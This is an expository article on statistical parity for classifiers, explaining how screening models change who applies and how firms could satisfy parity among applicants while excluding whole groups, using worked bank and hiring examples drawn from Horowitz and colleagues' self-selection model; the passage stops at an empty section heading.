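# Statistical parity for classifiers when people choose whether to apply

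## What statistical parity requires

Statistical parity is a fairness requirement for classifiers, the learned rules that lenders, universities and employers use to accept or reject people. A classifier satisfies it when it accepts the same share of every group, whether the groups are races, sexes, age bands or occupations. Researchers also call it demographic parity or independence, and *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists it among the most commonly accepted definitions of fairness.

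The definition takes its population as given, but people often choose whether to enter that population. A job-seeker who thinks an employer's screening software is unlikely to accept them may not apply, so the software affects who applies and therefore the acceptance rates measured among applicants. An employer that foresees this could equalize those rates by discouraging one group from applying. People disagree about what parity should mean in this situation, and the disagreement depends on a few quantities that are easiest to see in a small example.

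### A bank and two groups

A classifier f takes a person's features x, such as income, education and marital status, and outputs a prediction ŷ, which is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Each person has a true label y, which is 1 if they are qualified and 0 if they are not. The classifier's owner either learns y later or never learns it. The features may include group membership, z.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank with more mortgage applications than it can investigate. The bank uses a classifier to pick out the applicants likely to repay on time and investigates only those. Its records cover 6,000 experienced workers and 2,000 young ones. The counts below are for one of several classifiers the paper compares, and precision and accuracy are calculated from those counts.

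| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 1,400 | 140 |
| Qualified, rejected | 600 | 60 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 400 | 460 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 3,600 | 1,340 |
| Base rate | 33% | 10% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| Precision | 78% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 26% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 74% |

The base rate, μ_z, is the share of group z that is qualified, whatever the classifier outputs. The selection rate, r_z, is the share of the group that the classifier accepts. Precision, prc_z, is the share of those accepted who are qualified. The true positive rate is the share of the group's qualified members that the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of its unqualified members that the classifier accepts. Precision and the true positive rate are easy to confuse because they have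 the same numerator, which here is the 140 young workers who were accepted and would repay. Precision is 140 divided by the 600 young workers the bank accepted, and the true positive rate is 140 divided by the 200 who would repay.

### The definition and its looser forms

Formally, parity requires ŷ to be statistically independent of z. For a yes-or-no prediction this comes down to

P(ŷ = 1 | z) = P(ŷ = 1) for every z,

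so that each group's selection rate equals the overall rate. The bank's classifier meets the requirement: it accepts 30% of the experienced workers, 30% of the young ones and 30% of everybody.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, express the same property by saying that the people who receive a favourable outcome have the same demographic make-up as the population they come from. Young workers make up a quarter of the bank's applicants (2,000 of 8,000) and a quarter of those it accepts (600 of 2,400). Bargh and colleagues prove that the two formulations are equivalent. It also follows that learning that someone was accepted gives no information about which group they belong to.

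Few real classifiers have exactly equal selection rates across groups, so practitioners allow some difference. The difference form requires the gap between the highest and lowest selection rates to be at most ε (max r_z − min r_z ≤ ε). The ratio form requires the lowest rate divided by the highest to be at least τ (min r_z / max r_z ≥ τ). *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the Fairlearn software package for checking classifiers, defines both measures for any number of groups. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) sets τ at 0.8, the figure in the four-fifths rule of US employment law.

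The difference and ratio tests can disagree. Another of the bank's classifiers accepts 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young workers. The 9-point gap is within a tolerance of ε = 0.1, but the ratio of 0.78 is below 0.8. The ratio test is usually much stricter when selection rates are low. For example, rates of 2% and 1% differ by only one point, but their ratio is 0.5.

### What equal selection rates leave open

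Parity fixes one number per group, and many different patterns of acceptance produce the same number. The selection rate breaks down as

r_z = μ_z · TPR_z + (1 − μ_z) · FPR_z,

where TPR_z and FPR_z are the true and false positive rates. A learner can lower TPR_z and raise FPR_z, accepting fewer qualified people and more unqualified ones, without moving r_z at all.

The bank accepts 600 young workers, but only 200 young applicants are qualified, so precision in that group cannot exceed 33%, however good the classifier. It could be as low as zero, if the bank picked all 600 from the 1,800 who would not repay. Among experienced workers, the bank accepts 1,800 and has 2,000 qualified applicants to choose from, so precision could be anything from zero to 100%. Parity holds in all these cases. Equal precision is a separate criterion, which *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls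 predictive parity, and equal accuracy is another.

Statistical parity constrains acceptance rates, not a classifier's inputs, so it allows a classifier to use group membership, z. A group-blind classifier, which does not take z as an input, can accept groups at very different rates because other features often predict z. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this redundant encoding and regard simply leaving z out as ineffective because of it. A group-aware classifier, which takes z as an input, can achieve parity by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Parity is also possible without z at prediction time. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, give a method for numerical predictions that relies on estimating, from the other features, how likely a person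 is to belong to each group.

### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

Statistical parity does not use the label y, but Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that do. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group, so that people who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one whatever their group. Equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate. The classifier in the table satisfies equal opportunity, because its true positive rate is 70% in both groups. It fails equalised odds, because it accepts 26% of the unqualified young workers and 10% of the unqualified experienced ones.

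One complaint about parity is that it can rule out the perfect predictor, a classifier with ŷ = y for everyone. This classifier automatically satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds, but its selection rate in each group is the base rate, so it satisfies parity only if the base rates are equal. The bank's perfect predictor would accept 33% of one group and 10% of the other. When base rates differ, any classifier that satisfies parity must make mistakes. A group's error rate is at least the difference between its selection rate and its base rate, so if both groups have the same selection rate, their error rates add up to at least the gap between their base rates, here 23 percentage points. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) records the term "non-conservative" for parity, because it often forces a change in the status quo. Whether this is a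 drawback depends on one's view of the status quo.

Equalised odds and parity conflict more sharply. Suppose that experienced workers (group 0) and young workers (group 1) have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

r_0 − r_1 = (μ_0 − μ_1)(TPR − FPR).

Parity makes the left side zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, qualified and unqualified people have the same chance of acceptance, so the classifier is no better than a lottery. Bargh and colleagues prove this result and apply it to the bank. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, the bank's selection rates are 43% and 34%. The bank could achieve both parity and equalised odds by accepting 30% of everyone at random, but it would then turn away 1,400 of the 2,000 experienced workers and 140 of the 200 young workers who would have repaid.

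Equal opportunity on its own is easier to combine with parity, as the table shows, but the combination produces false positives. If the bank wanted to accept every qualified applicant, the common selection rate would have to be at least 33%. To reach that rate among young workers, it would have to accept about 467 who would not repay.

Equal precision, or predictive parity, can also conflict with equalised odds, as it did in COMPAS, a tool for estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Bargh and colleagues recount that its designers had aimed for predictive parity, and that a later investigation found the tool wrongly flagged African American defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants.

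### Accepting the wrong members

Dwork and colleagues objected to parity five years before Hardt, Price and Srebro did. The earlier paper's examples all depend on the fact that equal acceptance rates don't determine who is accepted within a group.

The most troubling practice that parity permits is what Dwork and colleagues call the self-fulfilling prophecy. A firm that wants a pretext for discriminating against a group accepts unqualified members of it at the rate parity requires, then later points to their failures. The firm harms itself too. A milder version apparently occurs in hiring, where auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms take less care to invite the strongest ones.

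The same result can happen without malice. Hardt and colleagues point out that a learner with little training data on a group may accept its unqualified members because it cannot distinguish them from the qualified ones. Filling the places at random does similar damage. If the bank chose its 600 young workers by lot, about 60 would repay, and a manager would see one group repaying one time in ten and the other nearly four times in five. *Machine learning fairness notions* concludes that several fairness criteria can be gamed and that parity is particularly easy to game.

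Ignorance of a group's circumstances can have the same effect. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority culture that steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that looks for talent among people in finance in both groups will pick the less talented members of the minority, and it can still satisfy parity. It makes this mistake because it ignores group membership, and knowing z would help to correct it.

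Equal rates for a whole group also don't guarantee equal rates for its subgroups. An advertiser that must accept HIV-positive and HIV-negative people at equal rates could still turn away everyone with AIDS, as long as it turned away the same share of HIV-negative people as of HIV-positive people.

Their own proposal compares individuals. Given a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, a classifier should give similar people similar chances. They did not give up on parity, however, and they describe what can go wrong without it. In their example, a minority makes up a tenth of the population. Nine-tenths of the minority fall into a segment with low credit scores, together with an equal number of people from the majority. If a lender shows everyone in that segment an advertisement hostile enough to drive them off, it loses 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority.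 Yet no one in the segment has grounds to complain of being treated differently from someone similar.

### Doing without a trusted label

The case for using parity anyway is that equal opportunity, equalised odds and equal precision all require knowing who is qualified, and that knowledge is often poor. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lent to them. An employer's record of suitable candidates may reflect little more than the opinions of the managers who chose them. If those managers marked capable young workers as unsuitable, a classifier could satisfy equal opportunity by accepting 70% of the people marked suitable in each age group and still repeat the managers' error. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) argues that equal opportunity perpetuates historical bias in this way.

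Checking parity requires only the predictions and the group labels. Bargh and colleagues give this as the reason for its wide adoption in professional and legal frameworks. It is also convenient for engineers. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) study numerical predictions and require the groups to match only at chosen cut-offs. They adjust a trained model to meet this requirement using records without true outcomes, and prove that the expected violation shrinks as the number of these records grows, however inaccurate the original model is.

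Statistical parity is both convenient and weak because it doesn't use labels. An auditor without labels can confirm that the bank accepts 30% of each group, but can't tell whether the 600 young workers it accepts are the best it could have found or the worst. Bargh and colleagues therefore want auditors to investigate, or at least estimate, differences in base rates before relying on parity. That is sensible advice, but if the labels are untrustworthy, the estimated base rates will be too.

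### Parity over which population

Adjusting a model on unlabelled records gives the promised result only if those records resemble the people it will later be used on. Parity in general also depends on the population, because a selection rate is a share of some set of people, and P(ŷ = 1 | z) has no value until that set is specified. Chzhen and colleagues' definition therefore requires independence with respect to a stated joint distribution of features, groups and predictions. Conditional statistical parity, a variant that compares groups only among people who share some permitted characteristic, amounts to requiring parity within narrower populations. All 8,000 people in the bank's table had applied for a mortgage, so it contains nothing about young workers who thought of applying and decided against it.

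Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, keep two populations apart. The training distribution, p, is the population on which the learner trains the classifier, and they take it to be everyone who could apply. (A real firm's data may well cover past applicants only, as the bank's do.) The induced distribution, p^f, is the population that the classifier f meets once people have responded to it. In their model, people look up the classifier's precision for their group and apply if it is high enough to justify the cost of a later test. The induced distribution is then

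p^f(x, y) = p(x, y) / A for people who apply, and 0 for everyone else,

where A is the share of the population that applies. Dividing by A makes the probabilities add up to one again.

Deciding whether to apply is self-selection. Most research on strategic behaviour has studied a different response, in which people change their features, as when a borrower pays off a credit card to look safer to a lender. Either response can make p^f differ from p, but they affect parity differently. Suppose the 8,000 people in the bank's table were everyone who could apply. If 200 of the rejected young workers changed their features enough to be accepted, the population would still number 8,000, and the selection rate among young workers would rise from 30% to 40%. If all 2,000 young workers stayed away instead, everyone's features and the classifier's output for each person would stay the same, but A would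 be 0.75 and p^f would consist entirely of experienced workers.

The bank's other classifier accepts 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young ones, so on p it misses parity by 9 percentage points. There are no young workers in p^f, so the experienced workers' selection rate is also the overall rate, and the classifier satisfies the definition exactly.

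## How a screening classifier changes who applies

If the bank's young workers all chose not to apply, its classifier would satisfy parity among applicants. According to Horowitz and colleagues, workers might stay away because applying can lead to a costly test, and the classifier determines how likely that test is to be worth its cost.

### The decision to apply

In the model, a firm hires in two stages. It first trains a classifier f and uses it to screen applicants. Those it accepts take a final test, such as a trial period, which reveals without error whether they are qualified. The firm then hires those who are qualified. Only applicants who take the test bear a cost.

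Being hired is worth 1 to a candidate, and the test costs c, a number between 0 and 1. A qualified applicant whom the classifier accepts therefore ends up with 1 − c, and an unqualified one whom it accepts ends up with −c. Applicants whom it rejects get 0, and so do people who never apply. If a is 1 for applying and 0 for staying away, a single formula covers every case:

u(a) = a · ŷ · (y − c).

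Candidates can't calculate this because they know neither ŷ nor y. They know their own features and the classifier's precision for their group, prc_z, which the firm or an outside body such as an auditor publishes. The groups can be any categories for which someone publishes figures, whether or not the law protects them. The firm, by contrast, has the true label of everyone in its training data and can work out ŷ for any set of features.

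A candidate with only group figures to go on has to average the payoff over the group. A share r_z · prc_z of the group would be accepted and qualified, and a share r_z · (1 − prc_z) would be accepted and unqualified. The expected payoff from applying is

r_z · prc_z · (1 − c) − r_z · (1 − prc_z) · c = r_z · (prc_z − c).

If the classifier accepts anyone in group z, r_z is positive and the sign depends only on the bracket, so the group applies if and only if prc_z is at least c. Everyone in the group has the same information and the same cost, so either they all apply or none do.

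Suppose the bank's investigation is the final test, and that its fees and paperwork cost an applicant half of what a mortgage is worth to them (c = 0.5). Under the classifier in the first table, precision is 78% for experienced workers and 23% for young ones. An experienced worker expects to gain 0.3 × (0.78 − 0.5), or about 0.08, and applies, while a young worker expects to lose about the same amount and does not. The classifier would accept 30% of each group if everyone applied, but only the experienced workers do. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2025) makes the same point about school admissions, where a guarantee of parity may fail in practice unless minority members believe that applying is in their interest.

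The selection rate affects how much a group gains, but not whether it applies. Horowitz and colleagues give an example with 15 candidates and c = 0.5. One classifier accepts ten people, seven of them qualified, and another accepts all 15, ten of them qualified. The first has higher precision (70% against 67%), but the candidates' average payoff is higher under the second (0.17 against 0.13).

### Accuracy among applicants

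The firm wants its classifier to be accurate on the people it will actually screen. Because whole groups apply or stay away, the induced distribution, p^f, consists of the groups that apply, in their original proportions. The firm's objective is to choose the f that minimises the probability, under p^f, that ŷ differs from y. This is the same as maximising what Horowitz and colleagues call induced accuracy:

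Σ a_z π_z acc_z / Σ a_z π_z,

where a_z is 1 if group z applies and 0 otherwise, π_z is the group's share of everyone who could apply, and acc_z is the classifier's accuracy on the group. The classifier appears in this expression twice, because f determines both how accurate the predictions are and which groups they count for.

The bank's classifier predicts correctly for 81% of the 8,000 people. When the young workers do not apply, its induced accuracy is 83%, although its predictions are the same. The objective includes only people who apply, so the 200 young workers who would have repaid a loan no longer affect the bank's score.

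A classifier's accuracy on a group does not always determine its precision, or whether the group applies. Horowitz and colleagues prove that a group always applies if the classifier's error rate on it is at most μ_z · min{1, 1/c − 1}, and never applies if that rate is above μ_z · max{1, 1/c − 1}. Between these limits, two equally accurate classifiers can have opposite effects. Suppose c is 0.7. The bank's classifier makes 1,000 errors on the 6,000 experienced workers, and they apply because its precision is 78%. Another classifier could also make 1,000 errors by accepting all 2,000 qualified workers and 1,000 unqualified ones. Its precision would be 67%, so no experienced workers would apply.

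### Naive, threshold-tuning and strategic learners

A naive learner maximises accuracy on p, the population of everyone who could apply, without accounting for these effects. The classifier's accuracy on the people who do apply can then differ from its accuracy on p. Horowitz and colleagues show this with simulated data on two groups. They hold the first group's base rate at 50%, vary the second's, and train an ordinary logistic regression on both groups together.

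| Second group's base rate | Cost c | Who applies | Accuracy among applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | Both groups | As expected |
| 15% | 0.8 | First group only | Lower than expected |
| 85% | 0.9 | Second group only | Higher than expected |

In the middle row, the group that stays away is easier to classify, because rejecting most of its members is usually right. A higher cut-off would have raised precision enough for both groups to apply, and accuracy would have risen too. A learner that anticipates self-selection may therefore have reason to attract a group that would otherwise stay away.

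The threshold-tuning learner, which the paper calls semi-strategic, can make that correction. It takes the naive learner's score, φ(x), and moves only the cut-off τ, choosing the value that gives the highest induced accuracy. Raising the cut-off usually raises precision, because it removes the least promising people first. Precision rises at every step (or at least never falls) exactly when

P(y = 1 | φ(x) > τ) ≥ P(y = 1 | φ(x) = τ) for every τ,

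that is, when people above any given score are at least as likely to be qualified as people right at it.

If the score has this property within every group, a group that starts to apply at one cut-off also applies at every higher one. Groups therefore enter in a fixed order as the cut-off rises, and the learner can't bring in a later group without the earlier ones. This order doesn't have to follow base rates. Precision equals μ_z · TPR_z / r_z, so a group with few qualified members can enter early if the score picks them out well. One group did so in a simulation with ten groups and c = 0.8.

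At the lowest cut-off the classifier accepts everyone, so precision in each group equals its base rate, μ_z. Groups with μ_z ≥ c then apply at every cut-off, and a firm that wants only those groups to apply can stop screening. If the bank invited everyone to undergo an investigation that cost an applicant a fifth of the mortgage's value, experienced workers would apply because a third of them are qualified, but young workers would not because only a tenth are. Horowitz and colleagues point out that inviting everyone looks like equal opportunity.

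The strategic learner accounts for application decisions during training by minimising the average loss over the people who would apply under f. Changing f therefore changes both the predictions and the set of people in the average. An application decision jumps between 0 and 1, which standard gradient-based training can't handle, so Horowitz and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that rises as precision passes c. They also penalise classifiers under which nobody applies.

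This learner gains accuracy differently from those in most research on strategic behaviour. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) study people who put effort or money into changing their features. They find that the institution gains accuracy by raising its cut-off, which makes it harder for qualified people to get accepted. When people choose whether to apply, the institution can also gain accuracy because people it finds hard to classify never apply.

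### Why the best classifier leaves one group applying

In Horowitz and colleagues' Proposition 5, the strategic learner can also adjust a separate offset for each group. The classifier's score is g(x) + v_z, where g is the same function for everyone and v_z raises or lowers the scores of everyone in group z. Any linear model that takes group membership as an input has this form. According to the proposition, if every group's base rate is below c, only one group applies under the classifier with the highest induced accuracy.

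The proof uses the fact that induced accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on the groups that apply, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The accuracy on any one group cannot exceed what the learner could achieve by training on that group alone. So no classifier can beat the best single-group accuracy, and the learner can reach it by training only on the group where that accuracy is highest and using the offsets to keep everyone else out. If two groups tie for best, the learner can keep both without reducing induced accuracy, but keeping any group with a lower accuracy reduces it.

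Members of the remaining group must want to apply, so the classifier's precision for that group must be at least c. The paper's main text includes this condition, but the appendix proof omits it. The condition matters because the most accurate classifier for a group with few qualified members may reject everyone in the group. Rejecting every young worker would be right 90% of the time, but then none of them would apply.

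The learner can sometimes avoid this by accepting very few people. Suppose the bank could identify ten young workers of whom eight would repay. If it accepted only those ten, precision would be 80% and accuracy on young workers would be just over 90%. If the best accuracy it can achieve on experienced workers is 83%, the objective favours keeping them out. The bank would grant eight mortgages instead of 1,400. Under Proposition 5, the objective favours the group whose members are easiest to classify, and that group may contain hardly anyone the firm wants.

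### Two ways to keep a group out

A learner with offsets can keep a group out by setting v_z to minus infinity, which rejects everyone in it. The group's selection rate is then zero, and its precision is undefined because no one is accepted. A candidate who applies neither gains nor loses anything, so the payoff is exactly 0 and a rational candidate is indifferent to applying. Horowitz and colleagues state their application rule only for classifiers that accept someone in each group, and in their proof of the rule they assume that a group facing certain rejection does not apply. This is reasonable, since even filling in a form takes some effort, but the payoff formula doesn't imply it.

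If μ_z is below c, the learner can also keep a group out by accepting everyone in it, which means setting v_z to plus infinity. Precision then falls to the base rate, so a candidate's expected payoff, μ_z − c, is negative and the group stays away even without a tie-breaking rule. An auditor who looked only at selection rates would see a 100% acceptance rate for this group and could miss that nobody applies. If μ_z is at least c, accepting everyone attracts the group instead.

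The paper's proof of Proposition 5 mixes up two ways to keep a group from applying: accepting all its members and rejecting them all. The argument is that a group whose members are all accepted has precision equal to its base rate and therefore stays out, but the construction sets the offset to minus infinity, which rejects everyone. The conclusion still holds, because either method works when base rates are below c, and changing the sign of the offset would make the construction match the argument. But the slip makes it unclear that the condition on base rates is needed only for accepting everyone.

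The distinction also affects the second half of the proposition, which says that when some base rates are at or above c, at most one of the groups below c applies. The proof uses the same reasoning as before. If outright rejection keeps people away, the learner can exclude the high-base-rate groups too, and it again does best when only one group applies. The claim can fail if people apply despite certain rejection.

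For example, suppose c is 0.85 and half the population belongs to a group with a 90% base rate whose features reveal nothing about who is qualified. Any selection from this group has a precision of 90%, so the group always applies, and the best accuracy on it is also 90%. Two other groups, each a quarter of the population with a base rate of 50%, can be classified with 99% and 98% accuracy. If only the 99% group joins the first group in applying, induced accuracy is 93%. If both join, it rises to about 94%, so under the best classifier, two groups with base rates below c apply.

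Horowitz and colleagues show that the firm can exclude any set of groups below c without changing its predictions for anyone else, so a firm with aims other than accuracy could choose its applicants to suit those aims. Rosenfeld (2024), a coauthor of the paper, describes its main result in the tutorial *Strategic ML* as learning's capacity to fully determine who applies, and warns that this capacity can create a false appearance of fairness. Horowitz and colleagues propose parity over everyone who could apply, which is meant to remove the firm's control over individual groups.

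### Excluding nine-tenths of the population

Horowitz and colleagues illustrate the gap between tuning a threshold and full strategic learning with 10,000 simulated people in two groups. The smaller group is 10% of the population and has a base rate of 30%, while the larger has a base rate of 70%. Each person has two features besides group membership. One is moderately informative about who is qualified in both groups. The other separates qualified from unqualified people almost perfectly in the smaller group but is uninformative in the larger one.

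An ordinary learner relies mainly on the moderately informative feature, because it works for everyone. As the cut-off rises, the larger group starts applying first. Depending on the cut-off, the threshold-tuning learner can have no applicants, only the larger group, or both groups. It does best when both groups apply, with an induced accuracy of about 0.86.

The strategic solution uses only the other feature, so only the smaller group applies, and induced accuracy rises to about 0.99. The larger group stays away because the classifier now, in effect, selects its members at random. Since 70% of that group is qualified, precision for the group is 70% at any cut-off. The paper does not give a value for c, but c must be above 0.7 to keep the larger group from applying.

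A firm can thus deter a group while accepting any share of it without regard to qualifications, and accepting everyone is only the extreme case. The classifier in this example also needs no group-specific offset. It applies one cut-off to one feature and keeps out the group with the higher base rate. Of about 6,600 qualified people in the simulation, some 6,300 belong to the larger group and never apply, so the firm gains 13 percentage points in accuracy but loses 95% of the people it might have hired.

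### What candidates know about themselves

These results assume that candidates have no private information about whether they are qualified, so all members of a group make the same choice. A young worker who was certain of repaying would apply despite the published precision of 23%. The bank's original classifier would give them a 70% chance of acceptance, and rejection has a payoff of zero, so their expected payoff at c = 0.5 would be 0.35.

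In *The Gatekeeper Effect* (Koren, 2023), an economic model by another co-author of the paper, candidates have this kind of knowledge. Each candidate receives a private, imperfect signal of how well they fit the job and applies if it is strong enough. A gatekeeper, human or automated, then decides who takes a costly test. If half of all candidates are suitable, the test costs half the value of the job, and unsuitable people almost never pass it, candidates apply when they judge from their signal that they have at least a 1 − q chance of being suitable, where q is the gatekeeper's accuracy. People therefore need at least a 50% chance to apply when the gatekeeper is no better than a coin toss, but only a 20% chance when it is right 80% of the time.

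Better screening therefore attracts weaker candidates, because they trust the gatekeeper to spare them a test they would fail. In Horowitz and colleagues' model, the same protection leads a whole group to apply when precision rises. But Koren allows private signals of any strength, so some candidates are always confident enough to apply, and a gatekeeper that passes at least some candidates cannot deter a whole group from applying. Screening can still discourage some people more than others. When two candidates compete for one job, the one the gatekeeper judges less accurately is more hesitant to apply.

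*Classification with Few Tests through Self-Selection* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) goes further and assumes that people know whether they are good or bad candidates. People can take a test repeatedly, paying each time, until they have results that the institution accepts. Suppose good candidates need four attempts on average and bad ones need six. If each attempt costs a fifth of the value of acceptance, good candidates expect to spend 0.8 times that value and apply, while bad ones expect to spend 1.2 times that value and don't. The institution classifies everyone correctly because only good candidates apply. The paper proves that an institution that sets the cost can always achieve this if the two types differ at all in their test results, and that nobody then needs more than two tests.

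Self-selection can sort individuals accurately or remove whole groups, depending on what people know. Real candidates fall somewhere in between. Borrowers know a lot about their own finances, while someone applying for a first job may have little idea how they will perform. The risk of excluding whole groups is greatest where people know the least beyond the published figures.

### Costs and the supply of applicants

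Proposition 5 also requires test costs that are high relative to the prize. If the final test is a day of interviews and the job is worth a hundred days' pay to the applicant, c is about 0.01. Precision would have to fall below 1% to deter anyone, and accepting everyone would work only on groups with almost no qualified members. A long unpaid trial, or a test that requires giving up another job, could bring c much closer to the values in the simulations. The model also gives every candidate the same c, although losing a day's pay is far harder on some people than others.

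Candidates in the model are also rational. They believe the published precision, compare it with the cost and act on the result. People who overestimate their chances might apply anyway, and people who distrust the employer might stay away even when precision is high. Horowitz and colleagues caution that their conclusions hold only under these simplified conditions.

They also state that the model suits markets with few places and plenty of qualified candidates, such as academic posts and executive jobs. A firm in such a market can fill its vacancies from one group, so it has no reason to worry about people who never apply. It does have reason to worry when qualified people are scarce. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that selects students for an aid programme by predicting who will benefit. Some of those selected decline, and their places go unused. A firm that valued each successful hire,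 as well as the accuracy of its screening, would have to weigh the loss from unfilled places against any gain from keeping a group out.

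## The case for parity over everyone who could apply

Under the constraint that Horowitz and colleagues propose, the firm still picks the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the people who apply, but only from classifiers whose output is independent of group membership, z. They reject the simpler step of hiding z from the classifier, because the remaining features can reveal z.

The goal is to minimize errors on p^f, the people who apply, while the constraint requires independence on p, everyone who could apply. The argument for this is that if independence only had to hold on p^f, a strategic learner could discard any group that made it hard to achieve, or achievable only with lower accuracy. A firm can change who is in p^f by changing its classifier, but it can't change p that way, so every group stays in the comparison whether or not its members apply.

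### Why parity among applicants can be empty

When none of the bank's young workers applied, its classifier satisfied parity among applicants. Any classifier under which only one group applies also satisfies it, because everyone in p^f then has the same value of z, and any prediction is independent of a constant. Such a classifier satisfies the looser forms of parity too.

If every base rate is below c, only one group applies under the most accurate classifier for the learner in Proposition 5, even without a fairness rule. That classifier already satisfies parity on p^f, so the firm would still choose it under a law that required parity among applicants.

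Switching to another criterion wouldn't help, because equal opportunity, equalised odds and equal precision all compare groups, and here there is only one group.

Parity on p is the stronger requirement. In the model, whole groups apply or stay away, so a group that applies has the same selection rate, r_z, on p^f as on p. Parity on p requires r_z to be equal for all groups, and parity on p^f requires this only for the groups that apply. The first therefore guarantees the second, but a classifier can satisfy the second and fail the first whenever a group with a different rate stays away. (The guarantee depends on groups acting as a block. If only some members of a group applied, the selection rate among them could differ from the rate for the whole group.)

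### Two groups of a thousand

Suppose a firm could hire from two groups of 1,000 people each, and the test costs 0.7 of the value of the job. In group A, 50% of people are qualified, and in group B, 30% are. The firm's features are more informative about B. The most accurate classifier for A accepts 500 people, of whom 410 are qualified, and classifies 82% of the group correctly. The most accurate classifier for B accepts 300 people, of whom 285 are qualified, and classifies 97% of the group correctly.

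| | Accurate screening | Strategic optimum | Parity on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in A (qualified) | 500 (410) | 1,000 (500) | 300 (276) |
| Accepted in B (qualified) | 300 (285) | 300 (285) | 300 (285) |
| Precision in A | 82% | 50% | 92% |
| Precision in B | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Who applies | Both groups | B only | Both groups |
| Accuracy among applicants | 89.5% | 97% | 86.1% |
| Selection rates on p (A, B) | 50%, 30% | 100%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
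| Parity on p^f | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Parity on p | Fails | Fails | Holds |

Under accurate screening, precision is above 70% in both groups and everyone applies. The strategic firm does better by accepting everyone in A. Precision in A then falls to 50%, so nobody in A applies, and the firm's accuracy is its accuracy on B alone. The firm satisfies parity exactly on p^f. On p, its selection rates are 100% in A and 30% in B, a wider gap than under accurate screening.

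An inspector who checked rates only among applicants would therefore fail the firm that both groups apply to and pass the strategic firm, which drove one group away. If the inspector checked rates over everyone who could apply (p), both firms would fail, the strategic one by more.

In the last column of the table, one classifier satisfies parity on p. It accepts the best 300 people in each group, and both groups apply. The firm loses accuracy by using it, scoring 11 points below the strategic optimum and about 3 points below accurate screening. It hires 561 qualified people, compared with 285 under the strategic classifier and 695 under accurate screening.

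On average, members of A do slightly better under this classifier than under accurate screening. Fewer of them are hired (276 rather than 410), but far fewer take the test and fail it (24 rather than 90). The group's average payoff is 0.066, compared with 0.060 under accurate screening and zero under the strategic classifier.

### When a base rate is above the cost

Now suppose 80% of A is qualified, so accepting everyone in A no longer keeps the group from applying. If rejecting everyone in A still does, parity on p^f is still an empty requirement.

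The case is harder when group A applies at every cut-off, even one that rejects all its members. Parity on p^f then has two groups to compare whenever B also applies, so it actually constrains the classifier, but it can also cause harm.

Suppose that accurate screening of A accepts 800 people, of whom 750 are qualified, and classifies 90% of the group correctly. B is unchanged. With no fairness rule, the firm wants B to apply, because B is easier to classify and raises overall accuracy to 93.5%. The two base rates now differ by 50 percentage points, so under equal selection rates the groups' error rates add up to at least 50 points, and overall accuracy cannot exceed 75%. A firm that has to satisfy parity on p^f does better by accepting everyone in B. B then does not apply, parity holds among the remaining applicants, and the firm is 90% accurate on A.

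So a group that would have applied without the rule no longer applies. Parity on p forbids that classifier because it accepts 80% of A and 100% of B, but parity might still allow other classifiers that lead B not to apply.

### Fairness that depends on who stays away

In a statement on the wider impact of their work, Horowitz and colleagues warn that a classifier can look fair by any reasonable standard among its applicants, perhaps only because it kept away the groups that would have made fairness difficult. They call this "an illusion of fairness" and say that it lets firms escape accountability. The firm in the example did not lie, since it published A's precision correctly and A's members drew the right conclusion.

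A firm can get this result without a strategic learner. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe a firm that women know not to apply to. Its hires may match its applicants well even though it discriminates. They call the people on whom fairness should be measured the "reference population". They argue that this should at least be the population on which the firm uses the model, and that there can be reasons to go wider, for instance to everyone who applies for similar jobs elsewhere.

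Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance*, simulated a job market in which this happens without anyone planning it. Some of the 50 employers hired from each of two groups in proportion to its share of their own applicants, and the rest hired whoever had the highest scores. The disadvantaged group was a quarter of the population, and its average score was 0.3 standard deviations lower. Each applicant chose one employer per round, and each group gradually shifted towards the kind of employer that had accepted more of its members in the previous round.

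Once a fifth of employers followed the parity policy, almost everyone in the disadvantaged group applied to those employers. The other employers received no applications from the group, so they would have passed any parity test on their own applicants without ever adopting a fairness policy.

In the same simulations, however, the hiring gap across the whole market closed more slowly when fairness-minded employers matched their hires to the make-up of the population instead of their own applicants. With 80% of employers matching the population, the gap had closed only about halfway, whereas matching applicants closed it completely with about 30% taking part. Dai and colleagues explain that an employer who matches the population can't give the disadvantaged group more than a quarter of its jobs, even if the group makes up most of its applicants.

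This result is a stronger objection to fixed shares of hires than to parity on p, which fixes the proportion of each group that a classifier would accept. If more members of a group apply, an employer can accept more of them and still satisfy parity on p. But the result is a reason not to assume that a wider reference population is better in every respect.

### When the training data come from past applicants

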